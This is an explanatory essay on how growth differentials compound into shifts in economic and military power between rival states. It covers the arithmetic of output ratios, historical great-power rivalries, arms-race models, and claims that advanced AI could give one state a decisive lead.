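# Compounding growth and the balance of power: when does faster growth give one state a decisive lead over a rival, and does that lead to war?

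## What does it mean for one state to outgrow a rival?

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the quantity of goods and services a country produces. It is usually measured by real gross domestic product (GDP), or real output, which is the total value of a year's production with the effect of rising prices removed. A growth rate of 3% means that real output is 3% larger than the year before. One state outgrows another when its growth rate is higher, and the growth differential is the difference between the two rates in percentage points. Historians and political scientists have long connected such differentials with the rise and fall of great powers. In the past few years, some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that AI could make these differentials much larger than they have ever been.

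Growth compounds because each year's percentage applies to a total that includes the gains of earlier years. An economy of 100 units growing at 3% a year adds 3 units in the first year and 3.09 in the second, and after ten years it stands at 134 rather than 130. The doubling time is the number of years an economy needs to become twice as large. At low growth rates, dividing 70 by the percentage rate gives a good approximation, so an economy doubles in about 35 years at 2% and about ten at 7%. At 30% this estimate is slightly too low, and the true doubling time is 2.6 years.

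Suppose one state produces 100 units and grows at 2% a year, while another produces 50 and grows at 5%. After ten years the first produces 122 and the second 81. The output ratio, meaning the faster-growing state's real output divided by its rival's, has risen from 0.50 to 0.67. The smaller state has outgrown the larger one every year for a decade but is still a third smaller, and it catches up only in year 24. People arguing about national power often confuse growing faster with being bigger.

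### Which economy is bigger?

Comparing two economies requires a common currency, and whether the United States or China has the larger economy depends on the conversion rate used. The market exchange rate is the price at which traders swap the two currencies. Purchasing-power parity (PPP) is the rate at which a sum of money would buy the same goods in both countries. Callen (2018), in *Purchasing Power Parity*, gives the example of a hamburger that costs £2 in London and $4 in New York, which implies a PPP rate of two dollars to the pound regardless of the market rate. Haircuts, rents and other things that aren't traded internationally tend to be cheaper in poorer countries, so market rates understate how much those economies produce. According to the World Bank's *ICP 2021*, which reports the results of an international price survey, PPP comparisons reflect only differences in the volume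 of output, while market-rate comparisons also reflect differences in price levels.

China's economy is larger than that of the United States at PPP but smaller at market rates. According to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), China accounted for 19.6% of world output in 2025 at PPP and the United States for 14.6%. Earlier IMF forecasts for 2026, tabulated by Statistics Times (2026), put China 11.7 trillion "international" dollars ahead at PPP and the United States $11.2 trillion ahead at market rates. PPP is probably the better guide to how many soldiers and home-built ships a government can pay for, and market rates to how much foreign oil or machinery it can buy. Callen points out a weakness of PPP, which is that the price surveys behind it come at long intervals and statisticians have to estimate the years between.

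The choice of measure affects the initial gap between two economies far more than their growth rates, because statisticians calculate each country's real growth from its own prices. In October, Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* that the IMF expects the United States to grow 2.3% in 2026. The IMF's July forecast for China was 4.6%, according to Investment Executive's *IMF expects world economy to grow a sluggish 3% this year*. That is a growth differential of 2.3 percentage points in China's favor. In international relations, China is then called the rising state, the one whose relative power is growing, and the United States the declining state. "Declining" refers only to relative power, since American output is growing too.

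### Why relative size matters when both are getting richer

For most purposes, a country is no worse off when another country gets richer. A richer trading partner buys more and invents more. But a rival's growth is also a security worry, because an army's ability to hold a border depends on the strength of the army across it.

The political scientist Robert Gilpin gave this worry its best-known theoretical form in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He defines power as a state's military, economic and technological capabilities, leaving out morale and leadership, and treats it as relative, so if one state gains, another must lose. Gilpin draws on John Herz's "security dilemma". Each group builds up its strength to feel safe, which makes others less safe, and they respond in kind. This process becomes an arms race when each side enlarges or improves its forces in response to the other.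 Germany passed five laws between 1898 and 1912 to expand its navy, and in 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which outgunned and outran the battleships of the day. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, call this naval race "indefinite" because it had no finish line and either side could hope to reverse a lead.

Gilpin argues that borders, trade rules and alliances tend to suit whichever states were strong when those arrangements took shape. As a state grows, challenging them takes a smaller share of its resources, so it becomes more willing to try. But Gilpin also stresses that states want things besides power, and that armies use up money and people that a society could put to other uses. A rising state may prefer to enjoy its wealth without challenging these arrangements, so a shift in relative size need not lead to a confrontation.

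### From Thucydides to Kennedy

The idea that uneven growth causes wars is about as old as the writing of history. Thucydides, the Athenian who chronicled the Peloponnesian War of the fifth century BC, wrote that its real cause was "the growth of the power of Athens" and the alarm this caused in Sparta. Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, treats the passage as the first statement of a general theory. Wealth and military strength in Greece had once depended on farming and land armies, which favored Sparta, but came to depend on commerce and navies, which favored Athens. Sparta's rulers could not or would not adapt, because their economy depended on slave labor and they feared that outside influence would set off a revolt.

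On this account, Sparta decided on war because it believed its position would worsen with time. Some historians think Athenian power had already peaked. Gilpin considers this beside the point, because the Spartans thought Athens was still getting stronger and acted on that belief. An expected shift in power can therefore matter even if the expectation is wrong.

Gilpin's 1981 book describes changes in the balance of power as a cycle. It begins with an international order that no powerful state expects to benefit from changing. States then grow at different rates until the order no longer matches the distribution of power, and a crisis follows. Peaceful adjustment is possible, but through most of history the crisis has ended in what Gilpin calls hegemonic war, a war that settles which state or states will dominate the system. Gilpin acknowledges that nobody can use the theory to forecast when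 such a war will come or who will start it, and that most wars grow out of ordinary distrust and escalation rather than this cycle.

The historian Paul Kennedy popularized the argument in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), which sold around two million copies. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers redux*, Kennedy (2023) restates the thesis that military strength rests on productive strength, which grows unevenly, so no country stays on top for good. He quotes Lenin, who in 1918 thought it inconceivable that the relative strength of the great powers could stay the same over "ten or 20 years". But Lenin's evidence was Germany's rise against England over half a century, and a shift that is obvious over that period may be modest over a single decade.

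Kennedy's own forecasts show how risky it is to project a growth rate into the future. His book came out when Japan's rise looked unstoppable. By the end of 1991 Japan's expansion had stalled and the Soviet Union was dissolving, and Kennedy admits that the book might well have been badly timed if it had come out three years later. The political scientist Henry Nau is harsher. He argues that, apart from Russia, the predictions fared badly because Kennedy's model ignored the domestic reforms that revive some countries and the delays that hold others back. Kennedy's forecast for China, at least, has held up better than Nau's criticism. Still, a leader who goes to war over a difference in growth rates is betting that it will last, and Japan's experience shows that such a difference can vanish within a few years.

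Sparta reasoned that fighting now was better than fighting later from a weaker position. The same reasoning leads to preventive war, which a state begins to stop a rival from becoming stronger. In a preemptive attack, by contrast, a state strikes because it believes its enemy is about to attack, so it has days or hours to act rather than years. Prasad and Welch use the historian Nick Mulder's term "temporal claustrophobia" for the pressure on leaders who see their position slipping. The bargaining theory of war has to explain why two governments in this position can't simply agree on a settlement that reflects the coming change.

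### The claim about AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all or nearly all of the economically valuable work that people do. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the abilities of the most capable humans. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, stresses that being much more powerful than an opponent falls well short of this, and cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as examples.

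The 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, is the strongest statement of the view that AI could give one state a decisive lead. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers developing a century's worth of military technology in less than ten years. In this scenario, once AI also solves robotics, machines take over physical labor and robot factories build more robot factories. Growth could then plausibly reach "the 10s of percent a year", and "within at most a decade" the leaders' GDP would far exceed everyone else's.

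An economy growing at 2.3% a year, the American forecast, is about a quarter larger after ten years. At 30% it would be nearly fourteen times as large. Prasad and Welch had earlier warned that the gap between American and Chinese GDP "could increase exponentially" if China developed transformative AI first, but any constant difference in growth rates, even half a percentage point, makes the ratio of the two countries' output grow exponentially. Aschenbrenner's version is new in the size of the growth rate.

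The argument makes three separate claims: the economic gap becomes large, a lead in AI is militarily decisive, and rivals would act to prevent it. Different kinds of evidence bear on each claim, so it is a mistake to accept or reject them together, as people tend to do.

Whether the gap becomes large is an economic question that depends on how automation affects growth and whether the rival stays behind. *Situational Awareness* is not entirely consistent on the second point, since much of the essay argues that China could build power plants and data centers faster than the United States and steal key algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. If so, both countries might grow extraordinarily fast, but at similar rates. The size of the gap therefore depends in large part on whether a lead in AI would widen by itself or shrink through copying.

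Whether a lead would be decisive depends on military capability, which GDP predicts less well than one might expect. Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 in a ground war of 100 hours. This is good evidence that better technology can overwhelm an army of similar size, but much weaker evidence about a nuclear-armed opponent, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence would overcome a nuclear deterrent by finding hidden submarines, sabotaging missiles with tiny drones and mass-producing interceptors. *Situational Awareness* also suggests that a lead of months might be enough, because a state could use AI to disable a rival's forces by hacking before AI has spread through the economy. In that case the military claim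 could be true even if the growth claim were false.

Whether rivals would act depends on what governments believe and how they decide. Aschenbrenner expects a limited window before someone pulls irreversibly ahead, when there would be "a big incentive" to disable the other side's AI data centers. Mateusz also raises the possibility of a "pre-emptive" Chinese strike on the United States, though by the definitions above it would be preventive, because it would aim to stop a future advantage rather than an imminent attack. The relevant evidence is how earlier declining states behaved and what today's governments say and do about AI. A government might strike over a growth gap that would never have appeared, much as Sparta may have feared an Athens already past its peak. But it would first have to take the prospect of such a gap seriously, and in early 2025 Mateusz found that the Chinese Communist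 Party treated AI as one major priority among many and had given no clear sign of seeking world domination through it.

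## How large must the growth difference be to matter within ten years?

Whether a government has reason to take such a gap seriously is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the rising state's output grows at a yearly rate of g1 and its rival's at g2, with both rates written as decimals (3% is 0.03). After t years the first economy is (1 + g1)^t times its original size, and the second is (1 + g2)^t times its own. Dividing one by the other gives the output ratio:

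R(t) = R(0) × [(1 + g1) / (1 + g2)]^t

R(0) is the ratio at the start, and the square bracket is the factor by which the ratio changes each year. With growth of 3% against 2%, the bracket is 1.03/1.02, or 1.0098, so the ratio rises by slightly less than 1% a year. The ratio doubles in ln 2 / ln[(1 + g1) / (1 + g2)] years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 3% against 2%, that is 71 years.

The table below assumes that the rival grows at 2% a year. The last column shows how long the faster-growing state takes to double its size relative to the rival, which is also how long a state half its rival's size needs to catch up.

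| Growth of the faster state | Ratio after ten years, starting level | Ratio after ten years, starting at half | Years for the ratio to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.10 | 0.55 | 71 |
| 5% | 1.34 | 0.67 | 24 |
| 10% | 2.13 | 1.06 | 9.2 |
| 20% | 5.1 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 30% | 11.3 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| 100% | about 840 | about 420 | 1.0 |

Small differences in growth can decide the balance of power over generations, as is commonly claimed, but not within a decade. Against a rival growing at 2% a year, an extra percentage point of growth raises the ratio of one state's output to the other's by 10% in a decade, 63% in fifty years and 165% in a century. Pritchett (2000) attributes Japan's transformation "from economic backwater to superpower" to a growth edge over the United States of only 0.8 percentage points. Against the same 2% rival, an edge of that size raises the ratio by about 8% in ten years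 and takes almost 90 years to double it.

Solving the formula for g1 is often more useful, because it gives the growth rate that a given shift requires: g1 = (1 + g2) × [R(t) / R(0)]^(1/t) − 1. If the rival still grows at 2% a year, a state must grow at 6.2% a year to raise the ratio by half in ten years, 9.3% to double it, and 28% to multiply it by ten.

The same difference in growth rates matters less when both economies grow fast. Growth of 12% against 2% multiplies the ratio of their sizes by 2.5 in ten years, but 30% against 20% multiplies it by only 2.2. All of these figures assume constant growth rates, and the ratios would be larger under superexponential growth, in which the rate itself rises.

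Growth of 30% a year occurs, but not in any economy that matters to the balance of power. Guyana, a country of fewer than a million people, began pumping offshore oil at the end of 2019. By the IMF's figures, its economy grew by an average of 36% a year from 2020 to 2025, to about six and a half times its original size. The IMF expects growth of 1.1% in 2031.

### Where the two states start

A starting deficit can cancel out a large growth advantage. If a state half its rival's size grows at 10% a year while the rival grows at 2%, it will be only slightly larger than the rival after ten years. A state a tenth of the rival's size would need to grow at nearly 30% a year to overtake it in that time. If the challenger is small enough, the absolute gap can widen even though the challenger is growing faster. An economy of 30 units growing at 5% adds 1.5 units in a year, while one of 100 units growing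 at 2% adds 2.

The United States and China illustrate how much depends on R(0). Kurtenbach reported that by October the IMF expected China to grow 4.5% in 2026. That is 2.2 percentage points faster than the 2.3% for the United States. If this difference lasted ten years, the ratio of Chinese to American output would rise by 24%.

At market exchange rates, China starts well behind. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which charts the IMF's October forecasts, puts American output in 2026 at $32.64 trillion and Chinese output at $21.55 trillion, a ratio of 0.66. Ten more years of the same growth would raise the ratio to 0.82, and China would need almost twenty to catch up. At purchasing-power parity, the IMF's shares of world output give a ratio of 1.34 in 2025, which ten years of the same growth would raise to 1.66. The same growth forecast therefore leaves China's economy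 either about a fifth smaller than America's or two-thirds larger, depending on how output is measured.

Neither result is likely, because the IMF doesn't expect the differential to last. In its April tables, it projects 2031 growth of 3.3% for China and 1.8% for the United States. A differential of 1.5 points would raise the ratio by 16% in a decade.

### Great-power rivalries since 1700

The European and Soviet rows below use estimates from Angus Maddison's *The World Economy: Historical Statistics* (2003), which reconstructs the output of most countries over several centuries at purchasing-power parity. "Russia" in those rows means the territory that later became the Soviet Union. The Chinese and American rows start from the IMF's 2025 shares and apply each country's real growth to calculate earlier and later years. For years before 2008, Chinese growth comes from the IMF series in *National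 Accounts* (2026), a page on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service, and American growth comes from the official US national accounts.

| Faster-growing state and rival | Period | Average yearly growth | Output ratio | Change in the ratio per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and France | 1700–1820 | 1.0% and 0.5% | 0.55 to 1.02 | +5% |
| Britain and France | 1820–1870 | 2.1% and 1.4% | 1.02 to 1.39 | +6% |
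| Germany and Britain | 1870–1913 | 2.8% and 1.9% | 0.72 to 1.06 | +9% |
| Russia and Germany | 1900–1913 | 3.2% and 3.0% | 0.95 to 0.98 | +2% |
| Soviet Union and United States | 1950–1973 | 4.8% and 3.9% | 0.35 to 0.43 | +9% |
| China and United States | 1990–2007 | 10.7% and 3.1% | 0.17 to 0.57 | +104% |
| China and United States | 2007–2017 | 8.3% and 1.6% | 0.57 to 1.08 | +89% |
| China and United States | 2017–2027 (partly forecast) | 5.0% and 2.4% | 1.08 to 1.40 | +29% |

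The industrial revolution made Britain the leading power of the nineteenth century, yet Britain's economy outgrew France's by only about half a percentage point a year. British output started at a little over half of France's, took 120 years to match it, and was 39% larger after another fifty. In a typical decade, the ratio of British to French output rose by 5% or 6%. Estimates for the eighteenth century are rough, and later historians have revised them, but the growth difference would have to be several times larger to matter within ten years.

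Germany's rise against Britain was faster, at 9% a decade, and Germany passed Britain only shortly before the First World War. German leaders in those years worried more about Russia. But Russia gained only about 3% on Germany in total output between 1900 and 1913, and it lost ground over the longer period from 1870, when its economy was about 16% larger than Germany's. If the German fear was reasonable, it must have rested on something other than total output, such as Russia's population, railways or plans for its army.

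The Soviet Union gained on the United States as fast as Germany had gained on Britain, but by 1990 it had lost those gains. Maddison's ratio of Soviet to US GDP was then 0.34, almost exactly what it had been forty years earlier.

China is the exception. Its growth differential averaged more than seven percentage points between 1990 and 2007, and the ratio of its output to America's roughly doubled every ten years, as in the 10% row of the first table. This did transform the balance of economic power. But China began at about a sixth of American output, so it still took about a quarter of a century to reach parity, and then only by the measure most favorable to China. A state that grew that fast from a level start would have been twice its rival's size within a decade, but none of these rivalries offers an example.

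An output ratio can also change quickly because one economy shrinks. Ukraine's output fell by 28.8% in 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion, according to the IMF. Venezuela's fell by about 60% in the three years to 2020. No great power in the table gained as much on its rival through growth in so short a time.

### Why fast growth rarely lasts

The discussion above assumes that a country's growth rate persists. Easterly, Kremer and colleagues, in *Good Policy or Good Luck?* (1993), tested this by comparing countries' growth in one decade with their growth in the next. They found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3, where 0 would mean that past growth had no bearing on future growth and 1 that the ranking of fast and slow growers never changed. Features that economists often use to explain growth, such as education and political stability, were much steadier, with correlations of 0.6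 to 0.9. If these features determined growth, growth should have been steady too. Much of the variation in growth came from shocks, especially changes in the prices of a country's exports relative to its imports.

Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, repeated the exercise with growth in output per person for up to 142 countries and two more decades of data. The correlation between a country's growth in one decade and the next ranged from 0.24 to 0.36, so growth in one decade accounted for only 6% to 13% of the variation in the next. For decades with two others in between, the correlation was close to zero. In their regressions, about 0.3 of a country's growth advantage carried over to the next decade, so a country that grows five percentage points faster than average can be expected to grow only about one and a half points faster in the decade after.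 Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Regression to the mean in growth rates has a large effect on the output ratio. If a state starts level with its rival and grows at 10% against 2%, extrapolation gives a ratio of 2.1 after ten years, 4.5 after twenty and 9.6 after thirty. If only 30% of the growth advantage carries over from each decade to the next, the ratio still reaches 2.1 after ten years, but on average it never passes about 2.9, so most of the fast-growing state's gain comes early. Over a ten-year horizon, this matters most when the boom is already old, because a government that projects the past decade's growth over the next one will usually expect too large a shift.

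Forecasters have made this mistake many times. Pritchett and Summers note that Paul Samuelson, in his 1961 economics textbook, saw a substantial chance that the Soviet Union would overtake the American economy by the 1980s. They also give an example of extrapolation that worked. Someone who knew only Denmark's income per person in 1910 and its growth rate around that time could have projected its 2010 income per person to within about 1%. Denmark was already growing at close to the world average, so regression to the mean had little effect on its growth. The leading economies have mostly been steady too, so most of the uncertainty in a forecast of the output ratio comes from the challenger's growth.

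Pritchett and Summers published forecasts for China that can now be checked. Starting from output of $8.9 trillion in 2013, they calculated that China's economy would reach $23.6 trillion in 2023, excluding inflation, if it kept up its 2000–2010 growth rate. A regression that allowed for past growth and for the tendency of poorer countries to catch up gave $15.2 trillion. Growth rates from FRED imply that China reached about $16.0 trillion, so the forecast based on regression to the mean was slightly too low, while extrapolation was too high by almost half.

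They were less accurate in other respects. Their work suggested that rapid growth tends to end in a sudden, large drop, and that China's authoritarian government and its wide discretion over business made such a drop more likely. But Chinese growth declined from 10.6% in 2010 to 6.1% in 2019 without collapsing in any single year. They criticized the IMF's forecast for China in 2014–18 for assuming too much persistence in growth, but it turned out to be about right. Their regressions put the size of China's economy in 2033 at $20 trillion to $21 trillion, compared with $60 trillion by extrapolation. The IMF's April forecasts imply that it will pass $22 trillion in 2031.

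The ratio of Chinese to American output fits the same pattern. It rose by 89% in the decade to 2017, and if 0.3 of that growth advantage had persisted, it would rise by about 21% in the decade to 2027. The IMF's figures imply a rise of 29%, so about 0.4 of the advantage persisted. Pritchett and Summers found a similar figure, 0.44, for countries growing faster than average, whose booms fade more slowly than other countries' slumps.

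### How measurement changes the ratio

The formula at the start of this section compares volumes of output. When people compare economies at market exchange rates, prices and currencies move the ratio as well. Each year it changes by the factor

[(1 + g1) / (1 + g2)] × [(1 + p1) / (1 + p2)] × (1 + x)

where p1 and p2 are the two countries' inflation rates and x is the change in the value of the first country's currency against the second's. A state can outgrow its rival every year and still fall further behind at market rates, if its prices rise more slowly and its currency doesn't make up the difference.

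China's share of world output at market rates fell from a peak of 18.5% in 2021 to 16.6% in 2025, according to Statistics Times' *China GDP* (2026), even though the volume of its output grew by about 20% and the world's by about 13%. Over those years the yuan lost value against the dollar, and Chinese inflation was very low. A staff report by the IMF (2026) describes deflationary pressure in China and a fall in its real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for differences in inflation). Forecasts of size at market rates give little warning of such swings, since the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes that real exchange rates stay where they were in August.

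Economists disagree about whether purchasing-power parity (PPP) is the better measure of national power. Paul Krugman prefers it, mainly because market rates are unstable. Frankel (2026), in *Europe, the US, and China*, prefers market rates, which by his calculation leave the United States 47% ahead. He argues that if China and the United States compete to put a naval base on a Pacific island, the relevant measure is how much their money buys abroad. He also shows that PPP figures are unstable too. Statisticians cut their estimate of China's output by 40% after the 2005 price survey, raised it by 21% after the 2011 survey, cut it by 16% after the 2017 survey and raised it by 5% after the 2021 survey.

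Those revisions are large compared with the effect of a decade of growth. At today's growth differential of 2.2 percentage points, it would take 24 years to reverse a 40% cut in the ratio of Chinese to American output, and eight years to reverse a 16% cut. Three of the four revisions are larger than the 10% that a one-point differential adds in ten years. Frankel seems right that instability is no reason to prefer PPP.

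China's growth rate is also in dispute. China reported growth of 5% for 2025, but the Congressional Research Service's *China's Economy* notes that some economists put the true figure at 2% to 3%. The United States grew 2.1% that year. If both countries kept growing at their official rates for ten years, the ratio of Chinese to American output would rise by 32%. If China's true rate were 3%, the ratio would rise by 9%, and at 2% it would fall slightly.

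If China grew more slowly than it reported, its economy must have been larger at the start to reach its present size. The table of rivalries, which uses official growth rates, puts the ratio of Chinese to American output in 1990 at 0.17. Maddison, who thought the official rates too high and used an older set of price comparisons, put it at about 0.36. On Maddison's figures, China's rise was still the fastest in the table.

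## How does faster growth turn into stronger armed forces?

Even an accurate output ratio is a poor guide to relative military strength, because output becomes force in stages. A government spends a share of each year's output on defense. Part of that money adds to the military stock, meaning the weapons, buildings and trained people that remain in service for years. The stock's effect in battle depends on its size, its quality and how well the armed forces use it.

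### The share taken for defense

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counts salaries, running costs, equipment, weapons research and construction as military spending. Only equipment and research are arms spending, so two states with equal budgets can acquire very different quantities of weapons. China's military spending, allowing for inflation, has tripled since 2000, but its spending on equipment has risen nearly eightfold, according to the Heritage Foundation's *China Isn't Just Spending More, It's Spending Smarter*. On those figures, equipment's share of China's military budget has more than doubled.

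How much a state can spare also depends on how poor its people are. Suppose output per person is $4 a day and people need $3 to live on. If output grows by 10%, the surplus above subsistence grows by 40%, from $1 to $1.40. A poor state that grows fast can therefore raise its military budget faster than its output without taking a larger share of the surplus. Data notes at Our World in Data compare military spending with this surplus instead of GDP, which makes the burden on poor states look much heavier.

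Comparing the military budgets of two states is harder than comparing their economies. In *Measuring Arms*, Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025) warn that gaps and errors in the spending data threaten existing research findings. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2025) built a price index for military goods and put China's 2020 budget at about $500 billion, which is 66% of the American budget and nearly twice SIPRI's estimate. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024) criticizes some high estimates for applying purchasing-power parity to items that China doesn't buy more cheaply, and for leaving out areas in which the United States spends more. The dispute is over whether China spends a third or two-thirds as much as the United States, a much larger difference than ten years of growth at today's rates would make.

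### Spending is a flow, and weapons are a stock

Most of the ships, aircraft and bases that a state owns today date from earlier budgets. Hildebrandt (1980), in *Military Expenditure, Force Potential, and Relative Military Power*, gives the standard equation for this:

S(t+1) = (1 − d) × S(t) + s × Y(t)

S is the military stock, d is the fraction of it that wears out or becomes obsolete each year, Y is output, and s is the share of output spent on defense. Next year's stock is what remains of this year's, (1 − d)S, plus what the state has just bought, sY.

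A value of about 7% for d is reasonable. Hildebrandt uses American service lives of 12 years for aircraft, 20 for vehicles and 30 for ships. The BEA, the US agency that compiles the national accounts, divides 1.65 by the service life to estimate the yearly loss of value on equipment for which it has no better data. Under that rule, aircraft lose about 14% of their value a year, vehicles 8% and ships 5.5%. Buildings lose less each year because they last longer.

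Suppose two states each produce 100 units, spend 3% of output on defense and lose 7% of their military stock a year. Both have grown at 2% for a long time, which gives each a military stock of 33 units. One then starts growing at 10%.

| Year | Outputs | Output ratio | Military stocks | Stock ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 and 100 | 1.00 | 33 and 33 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 161 and 110 | 1.46 | 39 and 37 | 1.07 |
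| 10 | 259 and 122 | 2.13 | 53 and 41 | 1.31 |
| 15 | 418 and 135 | 3.10 | 79 and 45 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 673 and 149 | 4.53 | 122 and 50 | 2.47 |

After ten years, the faster-growing state has more than twice its rival's output but only 31% more military stock. Its lead in output passed 31% during the fourth year. Military stock lags behind output partly because nearly half of each state's original stock is still in service after ten years, and these remaining stocks are equal. The rising state's budget is also only slightly larger than its rival's in the early years, so over the decade it spends 48 units against 33.

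The lag is shorter when weapons wear out quickly. If both states lose 15% of their stock a year, the ratio of their stocks after ten years is 1.50, compared with 1.19 if they lose 3%. If one state grows 30% a year and the other 2%, the stock ratio is 3.1 when the output ratio is 11.3.

The example treats all defense spending as an addition to the stock, but much of it goes to pay, fuel and repairs. Hildebrandt therefore proposes a measure, force potential, that combines the services the stock provides each year with the cost of the people and materials needed to use it. Pay and fuel depend on the current budget, so the true military ratio in the example would lie between 1.31 and 2.13.

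The slower state can also respond by raising its defense share. To match its rival's spending in year ten, it must spend 6.4% of output that year (3% × 2.13). To match its rival's stock in year ten, spending 4.6% of output throughout the decade would be enough. Against a rival growing at 30%, it would need to spend 34% to match spending and 13% to match the stock. Great powers have spent a third of their output on defense only in total war.

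### Measures of national power

The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) is the single-number measure of a state's power that political scientists use most widely. The Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* provides it for every state from 1816 to 2022. The index is the average of a state's shares of the world total in six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending.

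China has been the most powerful state in the world by this index since the mid-1990s, when its armed forces were far weaker than America's. It ranked so high because steel and population made up half of the index, and China had a lot of both. GDP doesn't emphasize steel, but like CINC it counts resources without subtracting what a state must spend to feed, police and govern its people. The political scientist Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that both measures therefore exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries. Nineteenth-century China, for example, had an enormous economy but lost its wars with Britain.

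Beckley proposes multiplying GDP by GDP per head as a rough measure of a state's surplus resources, and finds that this predicts the winners of past wars and disputes better than GDP or CINC. In 1913, for example, Russia and Germany had almost the same GDP by Maddison's figures, but Russia had 2.4 times as many people, so by Beckley's measure it had only about 40% of Germany's power. In the First World War, Germany defeated Russia while also fighting France and Britain.

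GDP times GDP per head is the same as GDP squared divided by population, so this measure of power counts any change in the output ratio twice. If populations stay constant, ten years of 10% growth against 2% multiplies the output ratio by 2.13 but the power ratio by 4.5. The choice of exchange rate also counts twice, so China, with a little over four times America's population, has 0.44 of America's power at purchasing-power parity but 0.11 at market rates. The Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026) applies the formula to forecasts at purchasing-power parity. Nothing in theory requires output and income per head to have equal weight, so the formula is better for ranking states than for measuring how far apart they are.

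Daniels and Chang (2021), in *National Power After AI*, doubt that any universal measure of power can work, because power depends on the contest. They cite Japan, which in 1938 had about half of America's population and a tenth of its output. Beckley's formula would give it 2% of America's power, yet Japan built a navy that could challenge the American one, because it put a very large share of its output into warships before the war. Once fighting began, the United States replaced its losses and Japan could not, so economic size was a better guide to the fourth year of the war than to the first six months.

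### What numbers are worth in battle

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a way to calculate the value of superior numbers. Suppose forces of A and B units fire at each other. Each unit of the first force destroys enemies at a rate p, and each unit of the second at a rate q. Then

dA/dt = −q × B and dB/dt = −p × A

and it follows that p × A² − q × B² stays constant throughout the battle. This is Lanchester's square law. A force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers, because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

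Under the square law, a force that outnumbers an equally well-armed opponent by 1.31 to 1 can destroy it and keep 65% of its own units. At 2.13 to 1, it keeps 88%. To fight on even terms, the smaller force would need weapons 1.7 times as effective in the first case and 4.5 times as effective in the second. So if the law holds, even the modest lead in stock from the worked example would give a considerable advantage in battle.

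The square law assumes that every unit can see and hit every enemy, that nobody retreats or brings up reinforcements, and that both sides fight to the end. When troops fire blindly into an area, or a mountain pass lets only a few fight at once, Lanchester's linear law applies instead. Strength is then quality times numbers, so weapons 1.31 times as effective would cancel the whole advantage. J. H. Engel showed in 1954 that the square law fits the American losses on Iwo Jima well. But Daniel Willard found little support for it in his 1962 study of some 1,500 land battles.

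Numbers and output are also weaker predictors of victory in whole wars than the law suggests. The political scientist Stephen Biddle, in *Military Power* (2004), found that the side with more people, troops or output won twentieth-century wars not much more than half the time. Biddle puts more weight on skill, especially the use of cover and dispersal and the coordination of infantry, armor and artillery. He argues that the coalition's losses in the Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive technological lead, were so low because Iraqi errors, such as badly prepared positions, left Iraqi troops exposed to the coalition's technology. Even a large conventional advantage may be unusable between states with nuclear weapons.

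### How a rival's growth feeds an arms race

So far the slower state's defense share has been a free choice. In practice each side reacts to the other, and the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson described that reaction in two equations, set out most fully in *Arms and Insecurity* (1960):

dx/dt = k × y − a × x + G

dy/dt = m × x − b × y + H

Here x and y are the two states' levels of armament. The first term in each equation represents fear. Each state arms faster the more arms its rival has, and k and m measure how strongly the two states react. The second term represents the cost of the arms a state already has, which discourages it from adding more, and a and b measure how strongly. G and H stand for grievances and ambitions that would lead a state to arm even if its rival had no arms. The two levels settle into a balance if a × b is larger than k × m, which means that cost restrains the two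 states more than fear drives them. Otherwise both levels keep rising.

Richardson kept these coefficients constant, but a given army is a lighter burden on a larger economy. One way to add growth to the model is to divide each state's cost coefficient by its output. Let k and m be 0.5, a and b be 1, and G and H be 5, so that both states settle at 10 units of arms. If one economy becomes 2.13 times as large as the other, its cost coefficient falls to 0.47. The new balance is 34 units for the larger economy and 22 for the smaller. The slower state's military burden has more than doubled, even though its economy hasn't shrunk and it has done nothing to provoke its rival. Above an output ratio of 4, these equations have no stable balance.

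The numbers are invented, and Richardson said the equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. The model is useful because it predicts that faster growth in one state raises arms levels in both.

### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany started with a much smaller navy than Britain, and even by 1914 its economy was only slightly larger, so it had a lot of catching up to do. HMS *Dreadnought* narrowed the gap because, as Sandhaus explains in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, the new design made every earlier battleship obsolete and so removed Britain's existing advantage. In terms of the stock equation, both fleets lost most of their value at once, and Britain lost more because its fleet was larger. Britain had added eight dreadnoughts by the end of 1909 and Germany seven, according to the yearly figures in *The Naval Race 1906 to 1914* on History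 Learning, a school site.

This near-equality didn't last. When war broke out, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or under construction and Germany had 26, according to 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race*. The article says that the race was decided almost as soon as it began and that clear-headed observers in both countries saw this at the time.

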